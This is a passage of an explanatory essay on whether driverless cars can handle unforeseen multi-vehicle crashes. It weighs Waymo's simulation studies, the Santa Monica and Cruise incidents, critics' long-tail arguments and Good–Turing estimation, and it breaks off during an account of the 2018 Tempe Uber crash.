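# Can AI Systems Handle Unpredictable Accidents Involving Several People? The Evidence from Self-Driving Cars and from Tests of Unfamiliar Situations

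## What an accident with several parties asks of a self-driving car

Self-driving cars use sensors and software to drive themselves. In several American cities, companies run them as taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. They face the same hazards as other road users, including multi-party accidents. These are crashes or near-crashes in which three or more road users affect the outcome, often through a chain of events. Judging whether the software can respond well to such an event when nobody foresaw it involves both engineering and statistics. It also requires a definition of "respond well", which an invented example can help clarify.

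A driverless taxi heads toward a city crossing at 50 km/h on a green light. A pedestrian waits on the near right-hand corner. A hatchback comes the other way, also on green. A saloon coming from the left runs the red light and hits the hatchback, which skids across the taxi's lane toward the pedestrian. The taxi and the hatchback would collide perhaps one second later, and the taxi covers 14 metres in a second. Such a collision is called a secondary crash, because one of the vehicles has already crashed.

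### Before, between and after the impacts

The saloon's speed gives a warning before any collision. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop even under hard braking (7 m/s²), so a saloon still doing 60 when it is 15 metres from the line will cross it. The taxi can detect this nearly a second before the saloon enters the crossing, and can respond well just by slowing down and staying out of the crossing. It can then avoid the chain of collisions, although it cannot stop the saloon from hitting the hatchback.

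The taxi's choices get worse between the impacts. The hatchback's driver has lost control, so the car's path depends on its momentum and tyres. Swerving right would take the taxi towards the pedestrian, and swerving left would take it towards the saloon. Its best option is probably to brake hard in its own lane, which helps even if it doesn't prevent a collision. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a taxi that slows from 50 to 25 km/h loses three quarters of it.

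The last phase begins once the taxi has been in a collision or come to rest, and many people die in it. In *Safety Benefit Evaluation of Secondary Collision Mitigation Braking*, General Motors engineers Vitet and Schebdat examined records of 24,333 crashed cars in a German accident database. Cars with more than one impact made up 21.5% of the total and accounted for 53% of the deaths. Violent crashes tend to produce more impacts, so the engineers also compared cars whose first serious impact was of similar force. About 1.2 people died per hundred cars when that impact was the last, compared with 7.9 when a second impact in the same band of severity followed.

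They then worked out how often automatic braking straight after the first serious impact would have stopped the car before the next collision, rollover or pedestrian strike. Moderate braking (0.3 g) would have done so in 9% of cases, strong braking (0.6 g) in 29%, and the hardest braking possible on a perfect road (1.0 g) in 55%. The calculation assumes that the brakes still work and that nobody else runs into the braking car, which makes these percentages too high, but it also leaves out the benefit of making a collision less severe without preventing it.

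A self-driving car could also try to keep driving after a collision instead of stopping. *Post-Collision Trajectory Restoration for a Single-track Ackermann Vehicle* (2026) showed in simulation that automatic control of steering and drive could return a car to its original path after an impact had pushed it sideways. In a chain collision, though, other cars may be blocking that path.

Engineers know less about this phase than about the others because motion after an impact is hard to model. For that reason, Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, left later collisions out of the simulations in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). The company justified this by noting that in 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles in its area (95% of fatal ones), either no further collision followed or the later one was no more severe than the first.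 These figures are less reassuring than they sound, because in the German data even a second impact of similar severity was associated with a sixfold rise in deaths.

A car can also do harm after the impacts are over. Before it moves, it has to determine whether anyone is lying under or beside it, which a robotaxi operated by Cruise failed to do in San Francisco in October 2023. It should also warn approaching traffic, call for help and leave room for ambulances.

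Handling an accident can mean at least three things: avoiding the collision, reducing the harm from one that can't be avoided, and behaving safely afterwards. A car may do one of these well and another badly. A taxi that brakes well before hitting someone but then drives off with the person under it has done only the second. A count of collisions would not distinguish it from a taxi that stayed stopped after the impact.

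### Which cars count as driverless

This discussion covers only cars with an "automated driving system", meaning software and sensors that do all the driving under stated conditions, with no human supervising from the driver's seat. The international standard *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* sets out six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere). At Levels 1 and 2, the software steers, controls speed or does both, while a human driver supervises throughout. Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 product. At Level 3, the software does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. In the standard's example, a traffic-jam feature encounters a crash scene and hands the driving to the human. Level 4 needs no such person within its stated conditions, and Waymo's taxis are at this level. Level 5 vehicles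 do not yet exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers. Level 2 crashes should be counted separately because they involve both the software and a supervising driver, who has often stopped paying attention.

### How the software drives, and where surprise gets in

Engineers usually describe a self-driving system as a sequence of stages. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses four stages, which are sense, understand, decide and act. Newer designs merge some of the stages into one large trained model, but the system must still do all four jobs, and the hypothetical collision can disrupt each of them.

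A self-driving car must first sense its surroundings, using cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to take readings many times a second. The simplest way for these sensors to miss something is for an object to block their view. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) models a line of three cars in which the front one brakes at 9 m/s², close to the limit of what tyres can do. The middle car hides the front car from the last one. Without driver assistance or a radio link between vehicles, the last driver can react only when the middle car brakes, which happens only after the middle driver has reacted, so the delays add up. At the crossing, a parked lorry on the left could hide the saloon from the taxi in the same way.

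Next the software has to recognise what it has sensed and track it. In Waymo's cars, one module splits the scene into dozens of objects, such as vehicles, pedestrians and traffic cones, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Crashes make this harder because two cars locked together may register as one, a person on the ground has a different outline from a person walking, and a loose wheel is neither a vehicle nor a pedestrian.

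A chain collision probably disrupts a self-driving car's predictions more than its other tasks. Waymo says its software forecasts many possible paths for each nearby road user. Because so many paths are conceivable, designers narrow them down with assumptions about how traffic behaves. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that predictors have fewer futures to consider if they rely on traffic rules, but that human drivers break the rules, for example by running red lights. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes a predictor whose guesses about where a car is heading are tied to a map of the lanes. The guesses improved for drivers who kept to the map, but the researchers expected them to get worse for illegal manoeuvres and suggested a separate module for those. A car sent skidding by a collision also leaves the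 mapped lanes, and its driver's intentions no longer help to predict its path.

A less obvious assumption is that cars do not hit each other. In *Integration Matters* (2026), the training method penalises traffic forecasts in which two vehicles overlap, and forecasts are judged partly on how rarely they show the main car colliding with another. This is sensible for everyday traffic, where nearly all forecast collisions are mistakes, but it discourages the forecast that the taxi needs, which is that the saloon is about to hit the hatchback. This is a research model, and commercial systems may handle collisions differently. A reliable alarm for situations beyond a predictor's competence would help, but work on such alarms began only in recent years, and the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes the area as still relatively underexplored.

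The planning software uses the forecasts to compare candidate manoeuvres by collision risk, legality and comfort, then picks one and passes it to the steering and brakes. Any error in the forecast carries over into the plan. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that unusual scenes also require something like common sense, such as inferring that a child may follow a ball into the road. It suggests using large language models for this, but concedes that their slowness conflicts with vehicle control, which works in milliseconds.

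Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components that run side by side. The fast one fuses sensor readings for quick reactions, and the slower one, a vision-language model, uses general knowledge to interpret camera images. Waymo's example of a scene for the slow component is a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Waymo (2026) still presents this pairing as its way of handling rare and complex scenes. The design is plausible, but describing it doesn't show how well it works. With one second to act, the taxi would presumably depend almost entirely on the fast component. The slow one could contribute more before the crossing, or afterwards, when the car has to make sense of a wreck.

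Fallback is the response when the driving system cannot or should not continue. At Level 4, the software must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane. If an event is violent enough to disable the driving system, the standard provides for a separate vehicle function that brings the car to a controlled stop. Many companies also use remote assistance, in which human staff respond to the car's requests for guidance but do not steer it. These measures work best when stopping is safe and there is time to get help. During a chain collision there is no time, and afterwards the car may be safer stopped somewhere else, but moving it may be more dangerous than leaving it where it is.

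### Rare, unpredictable, unfamiliar or out of bounds

People call accidents like the invented one "unforeseeable", and the word covers four different things.

An event may simply be rare, and how often it comes up depends on the distance driven. Something that happens once in ten million miles will never happen to most drivers, but a fleet that has covered 200 million miles, roughly the distance that Waymo reports, should have met it about twenty times. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) records a similar definition, in which rare events are frequent enough across a full fleet to cause problems but are absent from the documents that engineers wrote at the design stage. The industry uses the term "long tail" for the many kinds of event that are each rare but together not rare.

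Whether an accident is unpredictable depends on what anybody could have worked out in the time available. No driver, human or machine, could have anticipated the saloon if it bursts from behind a wall, but an attentive driver could if it approaches in plain view at 60 km/h. Red-light crashes are often predictable in this sense a second or so ahead, so a machine that misses one should not be excused on the ground that accidents are random.

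Some events are out of distribution, meaning unlike the data on which a system was trained. The same crash can resemble one company's training data but not another's. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) distinguishes new objects in an otherwise normal scene from changes to the whole sensor picture, which dense smoke might cause. A scene can also be unfamiliar when every part of it is ordinary. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) gives the example of moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking, all at once. Chain collisions are mostly unfamiliar in this way, because the training data includes millions of cars and pedestrians but seldom shows them in such an arrangement. Performance on such scenes is hard to measure.

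Finally, an event may lie outside the operating conditions, which are the roads, weather, speeds and places for which the system is approved. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish this from a gap in the training data. A Chinese sign is outside the operating conditions of a car built for Europe. A European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside them, but the car may still misread it. In a third case, the data included the sign but the training process failed to teach the system to recognize it.

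The invented collision happens at an ordinary crossing in a city where the taxi is permitted to drive. It is rare, at least partly predictable, and possibly out of distribution, but it falls well within the taxi's operating conditions. The operator therefore cannot claim that the car was never meant to face it. A company could formally exclude crash scenes from those conditions, but its cars would still encounter them.

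### Where opinions divide

Some people who study self-driving cars think they already handle accidents with several parties better than human drivers, who react slowly, look away and get drunk. Others think systems that learn from examples fail when something unexpected happens, so a good record in ordinary traffic is poor evidence of how they will handle extraordinary events. A third view, from engineering, is that designers can prepare a car for events nobody foresaw by giving it safe responses that do not depend on recognising what is happening. The disagreement depends on four questions: what crash rates show about collisions that follow other collisions, what driverless cars did in the multi-party crashes on record, what tests of unfamiliar situations measure, and whether a car that stops or requests assistance has made anyone safer.

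## The view that machines already cope better than people

Waymo's own safety researchers have set out this view in detail, starting with the observation that many drivers in recorded crashes brake or steer little, if at all, before the impact. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, suggest distraction, impairment and drowsiness as possible reasons. Software doesn't get distracted, drunk or drowsy, and its sensors cover every side of the car at once. On this argument, the machine's advantage should be even greater in an accident with several parties than in an ordinary one, because a person watching the car ahead can't also watch the car on the left.

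The researchers also argue that operators of self-driving cars can learn from far more collisions than an individual driver can. American drivers have a police-reported collision about once every half a million miles, according to an estimate that Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year needs about forty years to cover that distance. Over the roughly 200 million miles that Waymo reports, human drivers would have had about 400 such collisions and many more near misses. An operator can record every event, test new software against it and install the improved version in every car, whereas a person who learns anything from a crash improves only their own driving.

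This works best for events that recur in a similar form. It works less well for chain collisions, which vary a great deal. The sceptics' argument about kinds of event that no car has met starts from that weakness. The fleet has also driven too few miles to settle what happens in the worst crashes. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that it would take more than 10 billion miles of driving to show statistically that an automated system prevents deaths, and the fleet's 200 million is less than 2% of that. Waymo therefore turned to simulation, which required a human driver to compare its software with.

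### How people respond to a surprise

Traffic engineers long relied on fixed response times, such as 0.75 seconds for an event the driver expects and 1.5 seconds for something that intrudes without warning. Real emergencies don't fit these values well, because response time depends on how the situation develops, and there is often no clear moment to start measuring from.

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes an alternative that Johan Engström and colleagues proposed in 2022. They treat the response as a change of belief. The driver begins with an expectation, receives evidence that conflicts with it, and acts once enough of that evidence has built up. At the invented crossing, the taxi's driver (if it had one) would expect the saloon to stop at its red light. The clock starts when the saloon is first going too fast for that to look likely. It is no longer possible to doubt that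 the saloon will cross a moment later. The modellers call the interval between these two moments the ramp-up time, and they predict the response with a straight line:

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

They fit *a* and *b* to recordings of crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers had their eyes on the road. A child who runs out from behind a van produces almost no ramp-up, so the model predicts a fast response. A car that drifts slowly over the centre line produces a long ramp-up, because the driver waits to see whether it will drift back. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) supports this part of the idea, describing drivers in head-on emergencies as waiting after the first sign of danger before responding, which makes general-purpose reaction times misleading.

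Analysts mark the beginning and end of the surprise by hand, following written rules, so the model relies partly on human judgement. They work from a library that gives each type of scenario one initial expectation and one surprising alternative. A chain collision is harder to annotate because the driver's expectations fail several times within a second or two: the saloon doesn't stop, the hatchback doesn't get through, and then it doesn't stay in its lane.

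### The reference driver

Waymo combined this model of timing with a model of braking and steering to create NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". It represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger when it appears. Scanlon and colleagues point out that no such driver exists, because everybody looks away from the road some of the time. So NIEON is a harder standard to meet than the average driver.

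When NIEON brakes, its deceleration rises at 30 m/s³ until it reaches 8.3 m/s², values that the researchers took from human crashes and near-crashes. It can also swerve to either side while braking. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) observe in *Looking for an out* that researchers have mostly studied when people respond, and much less which manoeuvre they choose. Because of this gap, Waymo simulates three responses (brake, brake and swerve left, brake and swerve right) and keeps the one with the best outcome, which no human driver can do.

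A calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose the hatchback comes to rest across the taxi's lane, 25 metres ahead of it, and a driver in the taxi's place is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. The driver brakes as NIEON does and doesn't swerve. The car travels 3.7 metres and slows to 12.7 m/s in the 0.28 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. Stopping from there takes another 12.7² ÷ (2 × 8.3), or 9.8 metres. The two cases use the old fixed response times.

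| | Response after 0.75 s | Response after 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 10.4 m | 20.8 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 13.5 m | 13.5 m |
| Total distance to stop | 23.9 m | 34.3 m |
| Outcome at 25 m | stops about 1 m short | hits at 45 km/h |

Both drivers brake equally well, but the one who reacts more slowly has only about four metres left when braking starts and loses barely a tenth of their speed before the impact.

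### Replaying the fatal crashes of Chandler

Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo asked how the company's software would have fared in the 107 fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Waymo ran its first driverless taxi service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the crashes from police reports, photographs and similar records, without knowing who the client was or what the reconstructions were for. The researchers then excluded roles that a Waymo car could not take, such as those of motorcyclists and pedestrians, and crashes in places where it did not drive, such as roads with limits above 45 mph (72 km/h). That left 91 roles in 72 crashes.

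The researchers used "initiator" for the road user whose surprising action set off the crash, regardless of legal fault, and "responder" for the one who had to react. In each run, the software replaced one of them. It approached at the speed it would normally choose, and the researchers timed the approach so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They ran each case five times with the February 2021 software and kept the worst result.

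In the initiator's role, the software avoided all 52 crashes without needing an emergency manoeuvre. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across traffic without enough room, and a program that obeys signals and stays in its lane will not repeat those mistakes. The software may make other mistakes that no human would, and, as the researchers acknowledge, a set of human crashes cannot reveal them.

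The responder runs are more relevant to unforeseen accidents. The software avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%) and made four others (10%) less severe. In the remaining three (8%), another vehicle hit the car from behind, and the software could do little or nothing. One of those cars was stopped at a red light. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* had already noted that crashes caused by other drivers show the limits of avoidance.

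In eleven of the responder runs, the other vehicle ran a red light, as at the start of the invented accident, and the software avoided a collision every time. In each of the four crashes that it made less severe but did not prevent, a vehicle turned left across its path at the last moment. In the best case, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In the worst, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%.

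In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the car detected the danger early enough to avoid it with ordinary slowing or steering. Small errors in the reconstructions would probably not change these results. Some of the other 12 were near misses, and Scanlon and colleagues warn that slightly different positions or speeds could have caused collisions.

The figure of 82% still exaggerates the machine's advantage over people, because the sample includes only human responders who failed to avoid a fatal crash. Attentive drivers who stopped in time when someone ran a red light are missing from the data.

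The later study with NIEON corrects for this. Scanlon and colleagues excluded the three rear-end crashes, leaving 36. The software's careful approach was enough to prevent 20 of these. In the other 16, the car had to brake or swerve urgently, and the researchers handed control to NIEON at that point for comparison. The software avoided 12 of the 16 and NIEON avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. The software's advantage came mainly from responding earlier. In three of the six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid, it hadn't started to brake or swerve before the impact.

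Two crashes out of sixteen are too few to establish that the software beats an ideal driver, although the injury risk was lower with the software in all six cases where either had a collision. The result better supports the more modest claim that Waymo's software performed about as well as a person at their best, or somewhat better, and could do so on every trip, while people are at their best only some of the time.

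### Thirteen thousand staged emergencies

Waymo also tests its software on a much larger set of emergencies before it lets cars drive without a human driver in a new area. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the set used before driverless service began in San Francisco and central Phoenix. It contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them conflicts with a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest with a vehicle.

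Many of the scenarios began on a closed track, where staff acted out a conflict in front of a car that recorded it. Engineers then replayed the recordings to new software in simulation, sometimes changing the other party's speed or position to make the situation more urgent. They generated the most dangerous scenarios entirely by computer. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries. It had to meet this standard in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, and also in conflicts with vehicles overall and with pedestrians and cyclists overall. The grouping prevents good results in one type of scenario, such as cars cutting in, from hiding bad results in another, such as those with cyclists.

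Some of the scenarios involve crowds, which makes them more like accidents with several parties. Waymo's cars had encountered more than twenty pedestrians within ten seconds about fifty times as often in San Francisco as in suburban Arizona, so the testers staged scenes in which one person or a whole group breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. The software has to track each person separately and predict who will move.

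The software passed, but Kusano and colleagues do not report how many collisions it had or by how much it outperformed NIEON. Waymo also sets the passing standard by choosing how quickly NIEON responds, and it uses a stricter setting for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

The same paper offers evidence on the argument from fleet experience. Waymo's staff reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over from the software. They found that 106 of them (25%) had no counterpart in the library of scenarios, and they added new scenarios to cover them. Nearly half of the missing events involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways nobody had thought to include. The fleet did expose these gaps, but a quarter of the emergencies were still missing from the library after Waymo had been developing the method for about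 six years. Most of them were presumably far less strange than a chain collision.

Both sets of simulations tested software from 2021 and 2022 on surface streets, so they can't show how the cars on the road in 2026 would do. Waymo has applied the same kind of comparison to a more recent crash, but only to one.

### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. It was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo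 Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

Waymo presented the crash as evidence for its cars. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company wrote that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (from 27 to under 10 km/h) before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The post does not cite a paper or include the calculation. The model is probably NIEON, which matches the description.

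If so, the claim is plausible. The car would need to start braking only about a quarter of a second sooner than the human to make contact at 6 mph instead of 14, assuming both brake the way NIEON does. It is easy to believe that a computer monitoring the edge of a parked SUV would react that much sooner.

The claim also depends on the approach speed, which NIEON doesn't assess. Its model driver takes over only when the emergency begins, at the speed the Waymo was already travelling. Scanlon and colleagues say that the model cannot be used to judge how well a driver avoids emergencies in the first place, for example when parked vehicles block the view. On the same assumptions about braking, a person with the slower response who had been passing the double-parked cars at 12 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. It is not known whether an attentive human would have driven there at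 12 mph or 17, and Waymo's comparison doesn't address this.

NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, is investigating this question. Its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the inquiry on 28 January, mentions other children nearby, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, but contains no findings. The agency wants to know whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time, whether it kept to the speed limit, and how it behaved after the impact.

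The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements, released a preliminary account of the crash in March. It records that a remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The local news site Santa Monica Next reported in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) that investigators had confirmed heavy braking and found no evidence of speeding. It also wrote that the car "did not behave recklessly", which goes further than the board's account, which names no probable cause and leaves every aspect of the crash under investigation.

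### How well the case stands up

An obvious objection to the simulations is that Waymo ran them. Claims Journal's *Alphabet's Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021) noted that the Chandler paper was not an independent assessment. Waymo's researchers did take precautions against bias. They hired an outside firm for the reconstructions, kept the worst of five runs, and assumed in the later work that every part of the software ran slowly at the same moment, which is unlikely in practice. Before each launch, Waymo also repeats about 70 of its staged scenarios on a track with dummies and checks that the simulator shows at least as many collisions as the real car has. These precautions make deliberate or careless bias less likely, but they don't replace an independent test, because Waymo still wrote the software, built the simulator and chose the pass mark.

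The simulated behaviour of other road users is a more technical weakness. In the Chandler runs, the other party follows a fixed path and never reacts, even where the real driver braked. Scanlon and colleagues regard this as a handicap for their software, since people often do something to avoid a crash, and for two vehicles they are probably right. With more vehicles, it can instead favour the software, because a driver on a fixed path cannot react to a swerving taxi by swerving into somebody else. Most of the surrounding traffic is also missing from the reconstructions, because police reports seldom describe it. A lane that was full of cars on the day of the crash may be empty in the simulation, so the taxi can move into it without hitting anyone.

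Neither set of tests fully covers chain collisions. The Chandler study replaced only the first two parties to each crash. The taxi at the invented crossing would have been the third, so the researchers would not have simulated it. In the larger set of tests, Kusano and colleagues excluded follow-on collisions, in which a car stops suddenly or moves into the next lane to avoid one collision and another road user then hits it. They reasoned that estimating these would mean guessing how other people would probably behave. Their count also omits collisions in which something hits the rear of the car or hits it while it stands still. A car that brakes hard for a pedestrian and causes a pile-up behind it would therefore count as a success.

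Defenders of the simulations can point out that a car that avoids the first conflict also prevents everything that would have followed from it. The software did this in all of the initiator runs and more than half of the responder runs. This is a real benefit, but it applies to cars that would have been among the first to collide, not to a third party, which can only react to a crash already under way between others.

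The other reply is that the same skills carry over, because early detection and quick braking help the taxi respond to a hatchback that skids into its lane, whatever pushed it there. This is convincing for braking, since the stopping distances are the same. It is less convincing for detection and prediction, because the vehicles in these tests were mostly turning, crossing or pulling out under a driver's control. Crash rates from public roads, where other drivers react and traffic piles up, are a better check on this than any scripted simulation.

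## The view that surprise is where learned systems fail

Waymo simulated emergencies that had already happened or that someone at the company had thought of. Some critics think the real danger comes from events that nobody has anticipated. Two of the best known are Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, and Missy Cummings, a specialist in how people and automated machines work together who has served as senior safety adviser at NHTSA. Both accept that the software handles ordinary traffic well enough most of the time, but they doubt that this is strong evidence of how it will handle very unusual events.

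### Driving by resemblance

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, July 2023), Cummings argues that a self-driving car works on the same statistical principle as a chatbot. A language model guesses the next word from the text in its training data, and a driving model guesses what an object is, and how to get around it, from labelled images. Neither understands the situation, so neither can judge whether its guess is good enough to act on or has anything else to rely on when the guess is poor.

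Her examples include two crashes of Cruise robotaxis. In March 2023, one ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said a model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and discarded the lidar readings that located the rear correctly. In June 2022, another robotaxi predicted while turning left that an oncoming Prius would also turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The robotaxi stopped halfway through its own turn, and the Prius hit it, injuring people in both cars.

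The comparison with chatbots is loose, because a self-driving car also measures distances directly and engineers can write rules around the learned parts. But in the bus crash, the car hit the bus even though it had measured the distance correctly.

Koopman puts more emphasis on the training data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines an "edge case" as anything missing or under-represented in a system's training data, however common it is in the world. His team found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites.

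The harder cases combine familiar things, as a chain collision does. For example, someone resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign is a pedestrian waiting to cross, but someone holding a stop sign on a loose pole is a construction worker, and the car must wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

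Koopman also writes that, unless some equipment is defective, a self-driving car that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case. That goes too far, because if every mistake counts as an edge case, no crash could be evidence against the theory that edge cases cause the mistakes. His testable claim is that there may be so many kinds of rare event that no amount of training will cover enough of them.

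### Why a billion miles may not be enough

Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) illustrates this with simple arithmetic. If a car meets one unsafe surprise every million miles, engineers who test it for a billion miles will see about 1,000 of them.

Suppose there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each coming up once in 100 million miles. The engineers see each kind about ten times, and with luck they fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each coming up once in 100 billion miles, nearly all of the 1,000 surprises are different, and the engineers see only 1% of the kinds. Even if they fix all of those perfectly, the car will still meet an unsafe surprise every 1.01 million miles.

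The two cars have the same crash rate until a company starts fixing their faults, so no one can tell from that rate which one the company has built. The difference appears only in how much the car improves with the fixes.

Koopman calls this limit the "heavy tail ceiling". A heavy tail is a long tail whose rare events add up to a large share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that, because of this ceiling, repeatedly driving a car and fixing its failures might never make it acceptably safe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards might be unaffordable, even if all the evidence from known hazards suggested that the car was ready.

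These early statements are conditional, and one of the 2018 slides has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, is firmer, calling it impracticable to solve every edge case. His main evidence is that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and still encounter surprises. A heavy-tailed distribution would produce such surprises, but this evidence doesn't measure the distribution.

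### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians do have a way to measure it. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime work on the Enigma cipher, according to Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next event is of a type never seen ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ events recorded

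In an invented example, a company logs 1,000 odd events and sorts them into types, 120 of which appear exactly once. The estimate is that 120 ÷ 1,000, or 12%, of future odd events will be of a new type. If the fleet meets an odd event every 10,000 miles, it will meet a new type about every 83,000 miles.

The share of past events whose type appeared only once is an estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new type. Suppose the company has just recorded event number 1,001. It is new if its type appears only once in the full list of 1,001. If the events come in no particular order, the last one is as likely as any other to be a one-off, so the chance that it is new equals the share of one-offs in the list. One extra event hardly changes that share, so the company can estimate it from the 1,000 events it already has.

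This reasoning assumes that events are independent and that the world stays the same. Neither assumption holds perfectly on the road, where one storm causes many odd events and new kinds of scooter keep appearing. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) reports that the estimate is dependable for heavy tails, the case that worries the critics, but can fail for some light ones.

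How quickly the unseen share shrinks also depends on the tail. Berend and Kontorovich give the exact expected value after *t* events:

expected unseen share = sum over all types of *p* × (1 − *p*)^*t*

Here *p* is the chance that an event is of a particular type, and (1 − *p*)^*t* is the chance that this type has not come up so far. For a type that makes up one event in a hundred, the second factor is about 0.00004 after 1,000 events, so the type has almost certainly appeared. For one that makes up one event in a million, it is still 0.999. Common types therefore appear early in data collection, while most of the very rare ones remain unseen. If the very rare types together make up a large share of events, the total falls very little as more data is collected.

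The next table continues the invented example with three possible tails, all scaled to start at 12%. The first has about 470 equally common types. The other two, heavy and very heavy, have an unlimited number of types, each rarer than the one before. The 200th type is about 25% as common as the 100th in the heavy tail and about 42% as common in the very heavy tail.

| Odd events recorded | 470 equal types | Heavy tail | Very heavy tail |
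|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 0.4% | 3.0% |

With the very heavy tail, a thousand times as much data cuts the unseen share by only three quarters. An operator could find out which column applies to its fleet by plotting the share of new types against the distance driven.

### What counts as a new type

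The operator would first have to decide when two events are of the same type, and the answer depends heavily on that decision. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this outside driving, using 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity alone, such as walking or sitting, gave 14 groups. Separating them by the tilt of the sensor as well gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of recordings in thinly covered groups rose with each division. With much finer divisions, about 95% fell in groups with fewer than five examples.

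Whether a crash counts as new also depends on how its type is defined. Any large fleet has met the invented accident at the crossing if the type is "vehicle out of control ahead", but the accident is probably new if the type is "hatchback, struck from the left, sliding towards a pedestrian on the near corner". With enough detail, every accident is unique and the estimate is 100%. A figure such as 12% therefore means little without the definition of a type, and either side of the argument can choose a definition that suits it.

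The most useful definition would group together events that the software handles in the same way. That depends on what the software has learned, which its engineers can discover only by testing it. Waymo found that a quarter of 419 simulated collisions had no counterpart in its scenario library. That share is a rough real-world analogue of the Good–Turing figure, and it also depends on how Waymo's staff divided up the scenarios.

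### The crash in Tempe

The best-documented case of a self-driving system failing to interpret what its sensors detected is also the first time such a car killed a pedestrian. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a test vehicle, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

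The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar detected the woman about 107 metres away, 5.6 seconds before the impact. Even with the gentle braking that Uber allowed, it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres. But the software repeatedly changed its classification of her.

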